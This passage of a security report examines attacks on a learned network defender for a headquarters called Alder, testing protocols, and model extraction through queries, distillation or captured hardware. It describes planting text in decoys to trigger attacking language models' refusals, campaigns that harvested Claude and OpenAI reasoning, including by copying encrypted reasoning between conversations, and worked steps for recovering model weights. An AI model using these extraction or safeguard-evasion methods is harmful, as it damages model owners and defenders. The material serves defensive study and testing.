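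Most of the extra loss that Wrecker inflicted on KEEP came from returning to captured machines and causing more disruption there. KEEP scored −187 against the standard attacker and −317 against a milder version of Wrecker that used the new probabilities but chose its targets at random. When Rice and colleagues put 16% of the target weight on machines that the attacker already controlled, the score fell to −539. It fell to −773 at 32% and to −1,116 at the full 64%. Someone who had read the scoring rules could have thought of this tactic without watching the defender.

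Trident's results also show that training clearly helped the planner, but that an untrained planner could still do a good part of the damage. Masukawa and colleagues tested the planner before any training, with only instructions and a summary of past attacks. It lowered H-MARL Expert's score to −598, about 65% of the damage that the trained planner did. This comparison favours the untrained planner, because its average leaves out programs that crashed while the trained planner's average includes them. Across all four defenders, the planner worsened scores by an average of 183% before training and 628% after.

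The case for adaptation is stronger with the KEEP design. Trident drove a retrained version of KEEP to −2,084, nearly twice the loss that Wrecker caused, so by adapting it may have found a weakness that the hand-written attacker missed. However, Rice and colleagues used Wrecker against the released version of KEEP, so the two attackers faced different trained networks. The retrained version scored almost the same as the released one against the standard attacker, but that doesn't show it would be equally strong against Wrecker.

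In the H-MARL comparison, the seven-point difference between Trident and Wrecker is too small to rank them. Trident's score averages three runs of 500 episodes, while Wrecker's comes from 100 episodes in a different test program. The two groups got slightly different scores for H-MARL Expert even against the standard attacker, −133 and −136.

Wrecker was also not discovered independently. Rice and colleagues wrote it in the format that Trident's planner uses, and an example in the Trident paper already gives captured machines a higher priority than machines the attacker has only scanned, so they may have benefited from what Trident had found. Search can be valuable for finding a weakness even if a fixed script can then exploit it, much as people could copy the Go attack after a program had found it.

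A low score can also mean that an attacker is hard for anyone to stop. Rice and colleagues built a simple rule-based defender that sees exactly which machines the attacker holds, and their figures imply that it scores about −275 against Wrecker. No real defender has perfect information, so some of the gap between that score and H-MARL Expert's −843 is unavoidable. Still, the comparison suggests much of H-MARL Expert's loss came from how it detected and responded to the attack.

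The evidence shows that H-MARL Expert fails against a more disruptive attacker than the one it trained on, but not that the attacker had to adapt. This is worse for the defender, because a fixed script is easier to write and needs no access to the defender.

### How close real attackers are

A state could easily obtain the computing power. Trident ran on three high-end graphics processors and used openly available language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Getting enough practice is harder. An opponent of Alder can't carry out 2,400 complete intrusions on the real headquarters and have the network reset after each one, so they would need a realistic model of the network and a copy of the defender.

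Wrecker suggests a route that takes less effort. If an opponent can guess what sort of attacker the defender trained against, a script that behaves differently in a harmful way may be enough on the first attempt. Public benchmarks make that guess easier, since anyone can read the standard attacker's table. A designer who relies on keeping the defender secret but trains it only against a published attacker leaves this route open.

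It is less clear how well language models can run a whole attack by themselves. Shaikh and colleagues tested models from several families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, against H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4. On their own, the models failed to sustain an attack through its many stages, and even models specialised for cybersecurity had only limited success. Shaikh and colleagues instead propose having a language model set the goal and a reinforcement-learning controller choose each action.

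This seems to conflict with Trident, where even an untrained 7-billion-parameter planner did serious damage. The likely explanation is that Trident's planner writes one strategy, and the standard attacker's existing code carries out hundreds of steps without losing track. A weak model inside good software can therefore be a more dangerous attacker than the same model alone, and testing the model alone would not show this.

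The models in that comparison are also much weaker than the best now available. Masukawa and colleagues point to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. CAGE 4 doesn't test that part of an attack. The failures of smaller models are weak evidence that a state's best attacking agent would also fail.

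### What the simulators leave out

A red agent in CAGE 4 chooses from nine kinds of action, such as scanning, exploiting a service or withdrawing. When it tries to exploit a service, the simulator determines whether the attempt succeeds, so the agent never has to find a flaw in real software or write code that works on an unfamiliar machine. This makes attacking easier than it would be on Alder's network.

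The size and variety of the simulated network also matter. Claypoole and colleagues criticised CAGE 2 for its few machines, its narrow range of services and its rule that each side could take only one action at a time across the whole network. CAGE 4 is larger, has several defenders acting at once and makes actions take a realistic amount of time. But it has at most 128 machines, while Alder has 4,000. On a network of that size, a strategy that depends on checking every machine might take too long or attract attention.

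A simulated attacker loses very little by getting caught. Trident loses reward for failed and invalid actions, but not for being detected. A real intruder who sets off an alarm may lose a stolen account, a carefully prepared tool and the chance to strike during the offensive. Real networks also have staff who can change the rules during an attack, while the blue agents in these experiments kept the same policy however often they lost.

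Other omissions favour the defender. The nine actions don't include bribing an administrator, tampering with the sensors that feed the blue agent or stealing the credentials of the person who approves its actions, all of which a real intruder can do. Trident's reward also covers only the attacker's progress through the network. It gives no points for provoking the defender into harming its own side, although Alder counts it as a successful attack if the agent isolates 20 healthy machines in a day. An attacker trained for that goal might find weaknesses that neither Trident nor Wrecker has revealed.

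Moving an attacker from a simulator to a real network would also take a lot of work. Masukawa and colleagues acknowledge that people must rebuild Trident's instructions, log-reading rules and rewards for each new simulator. CybORG's emulation mode, which uses virtual machines, is an intermediate step, but the scores for Trident and Wrecker all come from simulation. Those scores are good evidence that these defenders have exploitable habits, but much weaker evidence of how often a real intruder would succeed.

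## Training and testing a network defender against attackers that adapt

One way to correct the habits a defender learns from a single training attacker is to train it against several. A small game shows how this can help and what its drawbacks are. Suppose that each hour Alder's network-defence agent can thoroughly check either the servers or the workstations, and an intruder attacks one or the other. The table gives the hours of service Alder loses in each case.

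| Defender's choice | Intruder attacks servers | Intruder attacks workstations |
|---|---|---|
| Check servers | 1 | 9 |
| Check workstations | 7 | 3 |

If the training attacker always attacks the servers, the defender learns to check the servers and loses one hour. An intruder who notices this attacks the workstations instead, and Alder loses nine hours.

The defender can instead choose at random, checking the servers with probability p and the workstations otherwise. The expected loss is p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 6p if the intruder attacks the servers, and 9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p if the intruder attacks the workstations. At p = 1/3, both are five hours, so even an intruder who knows the probabilities gains nothing by switching targets. However, this mixed defence loses five hours against the original attacker instead of one. The defender must also make a new random choice every hour, because an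 intruder who can predict the next check can again cause a loss of seven or nine hours.

### Training against a population of attackers

In self-play, the attacker and defender each learn by playing against the other's latest version. In the game above, this process never settles. When the defender checks the servers, the intruder moves to the workstations. The defender follows, the intruder returns to the servers, and the cycle starts again. Whichever version of the defender the designers deploy therefore has a weakness that an intruder can exploit.

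A method called double oracle avoids this by keeping the old policies. An oracle here is any procedure that finds the best response to a given opponent. The loop has five steps:

1. Start with at least one policy on each side.
2. Play every defender policy against every attacker policy and put the average results in a table.
3. Solve the table for each side's best mix of policies, as in the two-by-two game.
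4. Find the attacker that does the most damage to the defender's mix, and the defender that loses least to the attacker's mix.
5. Add these policies to the table and return to step 2. Stop when neither side can improve on its current mix.

If the loop starts with a defender that checks servers and an intruder that attacks them, the first round adds the attack on workstations and the second adds the check on workstations. The third round finds the one-third mix, and the loop stops.

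Nobody can calculate an exact best response on a realistic network. The policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method follows the same loop but uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best response in step 4. If the responses are exact and one side's loss is always the other's gain, the loop ends with a defence that no attacker in the game can exploit further. PSRO has no such guarantee, because training may miss the most damaging attacker. Neither method covers attacks that the simulator leaves out.

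The computation needed rises quickly with the number of policies. Ten policies on each side make 100 pairings, or 10,000 episodes at 100 per pairing, and every new policy needs its own training run. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used about 1,478 processor-days to compare ways of rewarding a defender, with 25 training runs per setting. Their simulators were simpler than CAGE 4, and they trained no attackers.

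Two experiments on CAGE networks test parts of this approach, with mixed results. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) trained defenders for CAGE 2 against one or both of its standard attackers. These are B-line, which heads straight for the most important server, and Meander, which explores one subnet at a time. A defender trained only against Meander did slightly worse, even against Meander, than one trained against both. Training against more varied attackers therefore did not reduce performance there, unlike in the two-by-two game.

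Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker, the hand-written attacker that had beaten it. KEEP had been losing more than 1,100 points on average against Wrecker, and three training runs improved that score by about 26, 72 and 109 points. Against a milder version of Wrecker, its score rose by 70 points in one run and fell by 52 and 124 in the other two. These runs show that training against a known attacker does not reliably repair the weakness it exposed, but they were short additions to one defender's training and don't test PSRO itself.

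### Representing the network as a graph

Many learned defenders receive the network as a fixed list of machines. They can learn that the seventh entry is important without learning why, so they fail when someone reorders the list. King and colleagues represent the network as a graph, with each machine as a node and each communication path as an edge. The first layer of a graph neural network describes each machine using its own features and those of its neighbours, and a second layer adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. The same function then scores the possible actions on every machine, so if an administrator adds a machine, the policy can score the additional actions without retraining.

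When King and colleagues shuffled the order of the machines in CAGE 2, the scores of their graph-based policies changed by less than 2%. A version that joined the machine descriptions back into a fixed list fell to −1,951, about as bad as choosing actions at random. On the original network, the better of the two flexible versions scored a total of −60.1 and the competition's winner scored −54.6, so flexibility made the score about 10% worse. Adding or removing a single machine usually made little difference, but both versions had trouble with eight extra workstations. King and colleagues tested at most 128 machines, and they warn that larger networks may need a more efficient design.

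The ability to handle a new network is separate from the ability to handle a new attacker. King and colleagues also made slower versions of the two attackers, which did nothing on about half their turns. In the worst case, the competition winner's score became 1,982% worse, while their own defender tolerated the change. But this defender was the fixed-list version, which fails when machines change order, so its tolerance of slow attackers can't have come from an ability to handle any network. It more likely came from learning one policy for both attackers. KEEP, a graph-based defender from the same group, suffered heavy losses against Wrecker, which also suggests this.

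### Working out who is attacking

The competition winner did badly because it tried to identify its attacker. It had a specialist policy for each of the two standard attackers and a rule for choosing between them. The slow version of Meander made it choose the wrong specialist.

Identification can still be useful if the defender estimates how likely each attacker is. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be CAGE 4's standard attacker or Wrecker. On a machine it fully controls in an unexplored subnet, the standard attacker causes disruption half the time and Wrecker does so 95% of the time. The probability of seeing three disruptions in three such moves is 0.5³ = 0.125 for the standard attacker and 0.95³ = 0.857 for Wrecker, so a defender that sees them can conclude that the intruder is 87% likely to be Wrecker. But by then it has suffered three disruptions, and the calculation assumes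 that it saw every move clearly.

In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) present a system that estimates attacker moves the defender can't see. It compares two successive observations and accounts for the defender's own action. One neural network compresses the change that this action doesn't explain into a short code, and another checks that the code is enough to reconstruct the new observation. A third network translates the codes into named actions. It learned to do this from 10,000 steps per attacker that the simulator had labelled with the true action, but a real computer network doesn't provide such labels.

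In CAGE 2, the system correctly identified the attacker's action and the machine it targeted 95% of the time for B-line, 78% for Meander, and 84% for an attacker that switched from Meander to B-line partway through. Samaddar and colleagues did not test whether these predictions improve the defence. Their defender did worst against B-line, the attacker whose actions it identified most accurately. B-line had privileged control of at least one machine in 903 of 10,000 steps, compared with 82 for Meander.

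An adaptive attacker can also fake the evidence. In the two-by-two game, a defender that is 80% sure of an attack on the servers expects to lose 2.6 hours by checking them, about half the loss of the mixed defence. If the intruder staged the evidence, the defender loses nine hours. Alder could reasonably use such an inference to alert staff or collect more data, but it should be slower to replace a robust policy with a specialist one.

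### Fixed rules and a fallback

Some limits shouldn't depend on what the agent has learned. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned policy with one that reflects operators' priorities, such as keeping a database available. If α is the weight on the priority policy, each action's probability is (1 − α) times its probability under the learned policy plus α times its probability under the priority policy. Operators can change α during an attack without retraining the agent, and Mujtaba and colleagues report that the method worked on networks of 16 to 61 machines.

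A weighting of this kind can't enforce a prohibition. If the learned policy assigns a 30% probability to shutting down the planning server and the priorities assign it zero, a weight of 0.8 on the priorities still leaves a 6% probability. Separate software should therefore reject any command that would exceed Alder's limit of ten isolated workstations an hour, or that would act on a server without a person's approval.

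Rules can also improve the response to an attack if the software applies them at the right moment. Rice and colleagues added a rule that restores compromised machines, and gave it exact information about which machines were compromised, which no real defender can have. When the rule waited for an agent to finish its current action, it recovered 67% of the extra loss that Wrecker caused KEEP and 59% of the extra loss it caused H-MARL Expert. When the rule sent orders immediately, the simulator discarded those that reached a busy agent, and the recovery fell to 49% and 14%. Against the standard attacker, the immediate orders left both defenders with lower average scores than they had without the rule. Software that sends an emergency command should therefore confirm that the command took effect.

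Alder also needs a fallback for when the learned policy becomes unreliable. Samaddar and colleagues built their defender as a behaviour tree, a hand-written structure of conditions and actions that the software works through at every step. One condition checks whether the network still resembles the training data, and a separate action restores the system to a safe state. Alder's fallback could suspend the learned policy, leave existing isolations in place and hand over to simple signature-based rules of the kind many organisations already use, with an officer approving any further action.

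Testers should trigger this switch in the middle of a simulated attack, when the usual approver is unavailable, and measure how long the switch takes and what Alder loses during that time. They should also let the attacker try to trigger it, since an intruder may prefer to face the simpler rules.

### Deceiving the attacking agent

Defenders have long used decoys, and because language-model attackers read what they find, a decoy can also contain text meant for them. The security company Tracebit sells decoy resources that raise an alert when someone accesses them. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) describes putting short texts on forbidden subjects into a decoy password record so that an attacking model's safety training, or its provider's filter, would stop the model. Sensitive biological topics worked on the leading Western models, and politically sensitive topics worked on Chinese models that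 Tracebit reached through Chinese providers.

The test used an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten deliberate attack routes. Five models started with low-level access and instructions to do as much as they could without destroying anything. Across 152 scored runs, the share that gained full administrator access fell from 57% without the planted text to 5% with it, and the share that completed any attack route fell from 91% to 15%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker in the test, the rate of gaining administrator access fell from 93% to zero.

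The effects are large, but the results come from a vendor that now offers the technique in its product. The runs without planted text also had no decoy, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of an ordinary decoy. The test also gave the attacking models no information about the technique.

An attacker who expects the trick could probably filter out much of the text. Tracebit has published its texts, so software between the cloud account and the model could remove exact copies. The software could also pass the model only material formatted like a password or key. Rewording the text would defeat the first filter but not the second. Tracebit's chief executive, quoted by The Indian Express, said that models keep refusing once the text is in their context, but an attacker could restart the model with an empty context and skip that record. A state could also run an open model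 on its own computers, where no provider's filter applies, and train it not to refuse. Tracebit did not test such modified models and concedes that the technique will not stop attackers completely. The alert is harder to avoid, and no run in the trial completed an attack route without raising one.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tests deception that doesn't rely on refusal, in 773 runs with seven models and nine techniques, such as false leads and layers of encryption that waste the attacker's time. This time the comparison runs also contained ordinary decoys. With all nine techniques in place, the number of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. For four of the models, a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys reduced it from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40.

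Tracebit itself says that more capable models are harder to deceive. OpenAI's Astra, one of the strongest tested, still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine techniques, though its average running time rose from 9 minutes to 81. Alder can depend on deception more for warning and delay than for keeping attackers out, and the delay helps only if someone responds to the alert. Alder's own agents must also be able to recognise the planted material, or it will mislead them too.

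### How scores can mislead

Designers who compare these defences by their CAGE 4 scores can easily choose the wrong one. Restoring a machine takes five steps in the simulator. If an agent receives another order before it has finished, the simulator silently discards the order but still deducts a point if it was a Restore. When Rice and colleagues turned off the check that stops H-MARL Expert from sending orders to busy agents, H-MARL Expert's score fell from −136 to −282, even though the actions carried out were identical in all 100 episodes.

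The challenge deducts a point for every Restore, even when it runs, but the published reward tables don't list this penalty. It makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's. The two defenders are 51 points apart, and 40 of those points come from KEEP ordering more Restores. A penalty may be reasonable, since restoring a machine interrupts someone's work, but a reader who doesn't know about it will take the gap for a difference in how well the defenders stop intruders.

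Chance also has a large effect on scores. Learned policies often choose actions at random from a set of probabilities, and the challenge's evaluation script does not fix those random choices. In repeated runs of KEEP against the standard attacker, these choices accounted for 88.9% of the variance between episodes. KEEP's average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, while the top two entries in the competition were 4.65 points apart. If those entries vary as much as KEEP does, each would need about 1,400 episodes for a gap of that size to exceed the 95% margin of error. Retraining adds more variation. Three runs of a repaired version of KEEP's training procedure produced average scores of −190, −219 and −317.

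A score taken at the end of each step can also miss short intrusions because, as Bates and colleagues point out, an attacker can compromise a machine and the defender can clear it within one step. They count the largest number of machines compromised at any point in the step. By this measure, in the simpler of their two simulators, defenders trained on a plain reward did better than those trained with elaborate penalties for each action and state. The plain reward gave a point when no machine was compromised and took one away when all were.

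Rice and colleagues examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results and found that none gave enough information for a fair comparison. They recommend five disclosures:

- the exact model file and code version, and whether the model is the released one or a retrained copy
- how the policy samples its actions, the random seeds, the number of episodes and what the reported spread measures
- what the testers scored, by what rule and in which scenario
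- which attacker the defender faced
- whether action counts refer to orders sent or actions carried out, and how many Restores of each kind there were.

Precision depends on what counts as a correct action. KEEP's Restores were correct 45.6% of the time when the test was whether the attacker really held the machine, but 71.6% when the test was whether the machine had an earlier alert against it.

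### A test protocol

For Alder, a test of the network-defence agent could run as follows.

1. Freeze the complete defender, including its fixed rules, decoys and fallback, and record the exact version. Train at least five copies from different random seeds, because one good copy may be luck.
2. State the attacker's budget before testing. It should cover the number of practice attacks, the computing power, what the attacker knows about the defender and how many attempts it gets in the real engagement. The 2,400 practice attacks that Trident used are a reasonable minimum for an attacker with a copy of the system.
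3. Run attackers that the design team has never seen. A separate team should write them and include a slow intruder, a highly disruptive one and one that tries to make the agent isolate healthy machines.
4. Train new attackers against the frozen defender, starting from several seeds. Choose the most damaging one, then measure it again on fresh episodes, because the best of several noisy results is usually partly luck.
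5. Use the same simulated networks for every defender in the comparison, with several policy seeds for each. Include a defender that does nothing and a simple rule-based one.
6. Report the result against the worst attacker and the average of the worst 5% of episodes, as well as the overall mean. Count the events in Alder's threat table separately, so that a good score can't hide them.

Testers should also plot the defender's score against the number of practice attacks. If the score is still falling when the budget runs out, a more patient opponent would probably do more damage than the test found. If the designers then change the defender to fix a weakness, the testers need to train new attackers against the changed version.

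## How a model is copied through queries or captured hardware

An opponent who wants to practise thousands of attacks needs a copy of the model. The opponent can build one from the model's answers to queries or take one from captured hardware.

### The extraction loop

Copying a model by query works much like ordinary training, except that the target model supplies the correct answers. An opponent who controls some of Alder's partner accounts could copy the image classifier in four steps:

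1. Choose a batch of inputs, such as aerial photographs of vehicles.
2. Send them through the accounts and record each label and confidence score.
3. Train a substitute model to give the same answers.
4. Use the substitute to choose more informative inputs, such as photographs it is unsure about, and return to step 2.

When to stop depends on what the copy is for. A company building a rival product needs a copy that does the task well, while an opponent trying to evade the classifier needs one that makes the same decisions, including the same mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. A copy that also gets 90 right, but errs on ten different images, agrees with the original on only 80. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a copy can even be more accurate than the original and still match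 it poorly.

The hardest goal is to recover the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An attacker who has them has white-box access.

### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Logistic regression is a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no answer. It multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and converts the sum into a probability:

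- p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The attacker doesn't know the d weights or the constant, which makes d + 1 unknowns. Rearranging the formula gives:

- ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and received p, so each answer provides one linear equation. With d + 1 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for everything. Here is a model with two features:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
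|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 | β = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0474 | −3 | w₂ = −1 |

Each query has to add new information. Three points on a single line would not be enough, because the answer at the third would follow from the other two. After these three queries, the attacker can predict every answer the model will give. They also know that the model switches from no to yes where 3x₁ − x₂ = 2, so they can calculate the smallest change that moves an input across that boundary.

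Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions that they had trained on a range of data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. The number of queries depends on the number of features and not on the amount of training data, so a model that was expensive to train can take as few queries to copy as a cheap one. The attacker can also send all the queries in one batch, since none depends on an earlier answer.

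### When the model returns only a label

If the owner withholds the probability, each answer shows only which side of the boundary an input is on. In the example, the model returns no at (0, 0) and yes at (1, 0), so the boundary crosses the line between them. It returns no at the halfway point, so the crossing is between there and (1, 0). Each further query halves the remaining interval, and 20 queries locate the crossing to within a millionth of the original distance. Two crossings determine the boundary in this example, and a model with d features needs d crossings. A model with 40 features therefore takes about 800 queries, compared with 41 when the probability is returned.

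An attacker who sees only labels can recover the model's decisions, which is enough for evasion, but not its confidence. Doubling all the weights and the constant would change the probabilities but leave every label the same.

The label-only attacks of Tramèr and colleagues produced copies that agreed with the target models on more than 99% of possible inputs. For neural networks and models with several classes, though, they needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used the models' confidence scores. Hiding the scores therefore increases the number of queries an attacker needs but does not prevent copying.

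### Why attackers approximate deep networks

A neural network passes its input through one or more hidden layers, which makes the attacker's equations nonlinear. The attacker has to guess the weights and adjust them step by step, and may end up with a copy that matches the recorded answers but differs from the original on other inputs. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small network with one hidden layer and 2,225 unknown weights. Their copy agreed with it on 98.2% of test inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

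Attackers can recover some small networks almost exactly. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered the weights of a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters, using about 3 million queries. Modern vision models often have tens of millions of parameters, so attackers usually settle for a substitute that behaves similarly but may have a different internal structure.

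Papernot and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017) that such a substitute is good enough for evasion. They started with a small set of images and saw only the target's labels. After each round of training the substitute, they altered the images in the direction that most changed its output, then had the target label the new versions. This concentrated the queries near the boundaries between classes, which an evasion attack has to cross.

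Later methods reduced what the attacker needs to know. For *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz queried their targets with large collections of ordinary photographs that need not come from the target's field. They made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30. *ActiveThief* (2020), by Pal and colleagues, needed fewer queries because it used active learning, choosing the public examples expected to teach the substitute most.

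Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi removed the need for images in *MAZE* (2021). One network generates artificial inputs for which the substitute and the target give different answers, and the substitute learns from the target's. The attacker can't see how the target calculates its answers, so they estimate how sensitive it is by changing an input slightly and comparing the target's answers before and after. The attack takes millions of queries.

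Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) conclude from this history in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* that the barriers for attackers keep falling. Attackers do need less knowledge than before, but data-free extraction needs extra queries to make up for the missing images. An intelligence service with its own archive of aerial photographs would have little reason to use data-free extraction against Alder.

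### Language models

Nobody has publicly shown that queries can recover the full weights of a large commercial language model, but Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). This layer is a matrix. In its last step, the model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by the matrix to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries and h may be only a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects more than h full sets of scores can find h by counting those ways, and can reconstruct the matrix up to an unknown linear transformation. For two older OpenAI models, this cost less than $20. The attack depended on interface features that exposed information about the scores, and providers have since restricted them.

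Attackers can copy far more of a language model's usefulness by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term adversarial distillation only for systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. The resulting model can do similar work to the original without having the same weights or making the same mistakes.

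US developers allege that Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic based its attribution on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies.

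The alleged volumes have since grown. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Alibaba did not immediately respond to CNA's request for comment.

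Some campaigns also sought the model's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer. Reasoning helps the copier much as a probability does in logistic regression, because each query reveals more than the final answer. Alibaba-linked operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). OpenAI encrypts the reasoning it sends to users' software, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) explains that attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to transcribe it in another. OpenAI says it has since blocked this method.

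On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from about 4,000 users. That is roughly four each, so a limit on queries per account would not have stopped them. The attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but, as CyberScoop notes, published no technical evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

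The US government supports the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. But it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5's release in August.

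Several developers and agencies describe similar behaviour, so large campaigns likely took place. How much these campaigns achieved is less clear, because counts of exchanges measure the copiers' effort and not what their models gained. The accusers also have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

The campaigns matter to a headquarters like Alder mainly because they show that organisations can run thousands of accounts together for months. An opponent with a distilled model could also attack it with white-box methods on their own computers.

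### Taking the model from captured hardware

Ukraine has captured equipment comparable to Alder's drone, which carries its detector on board. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can select its own targets, and identified its computing module as an Nvidia Jetson Orin. The analysis describes the components but doesn't say whether anyone recovered the model.

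The easiest method is to copy the model file from storage. Encryption makes this harder, but the device has to decrypt the model to run it, and a drone that works offline must carry the key or some means of obtaining it. Phone apps have the same problem. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 1,468 apps that used machine learning and found that 41% left their models unprotected. Simple analysis of the running app still extracted the models from 66% of the protected apps. Military hardware may have much better protection, so these percentages don't carry over to drones.

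An attacker who can't read the file may still learn about the model from a side channel, a physical signal the hardware gives off as it calculates. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. The attacker guesses several values for a weight, predicts the signal each should produce, and keeps the value that best fits many measurements. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina and colleagues used this method to recover the structure and weights of small neural networks running on microcontrollers.

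Larger chips are harder because they perform many calculations at once. Kurian and colleagues' *TPUXtract* (2025) used electromagnetic measurements of a Google Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running models on small devices, to recover details such as the type and size of each layer with 99.91% accuracy. It did not recover the weights, but knowing the structure would help an attacker build a close substitute. These were laboratory demonstrations on working devices, with probes close to the chip and time for repeated measurements. They don't show that the same methods would work on a damaged drone with shielding.

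A working drone also lets its captor query the detector without an account, a daily limit or anyone watching. If the detector handles 30 images a second, the captor can collect about 2.6 million answers a day. Collecting the same number through 40 of Alder's partner accounts, at a combined 20,000 images a day, would take more than four months. Capture therefore makes even the methods that need the most queries practical, provided the unit still runs and accepts images from its captor.

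### Rehearsing attacks on the copy

Schwarzer and colleagues, writing for a NATO audience, warn that an attacker who has a replica of a military model can practise evasion in private. Alder would then have no failed attempts to learn from.

Copying a model first can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by reconstructing the faces of 40 people in a recognition model's training data. Attacking the original model directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. They used 41,216 queries to make a copy, then reconstructed the faces offline, with results that looked the same as those from the original. At 20,000 queries a day, this would cut the querying time from 40 days to just over two. Evasion is a different goal from reconstructing faces, so the saving for a camouflage designer could be larger or smaller.

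Rehearsing attacks on a substitute model only helps if they also work on the original. Papernot and colleagues found that 84% of the altered digit images they designed on their substitute also fooled the target, a network hosted by the company MetaMind. When they used simple logistic regressions as substitutes for models hosted by Amazon and Google, the rates were 96% and 89%.

Most attacks built on the substitute for the MetaMind network worked, even though the substitute labelled only about 81% of test digits correctly. A substitute can mislabel many ordinary images and still have decision boundaries close enough to the target's for the same altered image to cross both.

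These rates come from small greyscale images that the attackers could alter pixel by pixel. Paint on a vehicle has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, so physical camouflage designed on a substitute model may transfer much less often. The rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017), Liu and colleagues used larger photographs and found that attacks meant to cause any wrong label transferred easily, while those meant to cause one particular wrong label almost never did unless they were designed against several models at once. Hiding a tank would therefore be easier than making an ambulance look like one, because the model only has to fail to recognise the tank.

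Alder's threat table counts the classifier as copied when a substitute gives the same label on 90% of new images. The MetaMind substitute would probably have failed that test and still been dangerous. Alder's testers should therefore build substitutes with the opponent's full budget, design attacks on them and count how many also fool the original classifier and the drone's detector. They should repeat this with smaller budgets, since the opponent may have a useful copy long before it reaches 90% agreement.

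## Detecting and limiting model extraction

To copy Alder's image classifier through partner accounts, an opponent has to send it thousands of images, which may differ from those that honest analysts send. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first methods to look for such differences. Researchers still use the method as a baseline.

### How PRADA detects an attack

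PRADA examines each client's queries separately. It compares the content of the images and ignores when they arrive.

1. The model labels a new image. PRADA then measures how far the image is from earlier ones by the same client that got the same label. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values.
2. PRADA records only the smallest of these distances. If the new image has two pixels with values (0.5, 0.9) and the earlier ones are (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), the distances are 0.5 and 0.1, and PRADA records 0.1.
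3. Once it has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and runs a Shapiro-Wilk test on the rest. The result, W, is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve and lower if they don't.
4. PRADA reports an attack if W falls below a threshold, δ.

To save memory, it compares new images with only some of the earlier ones.

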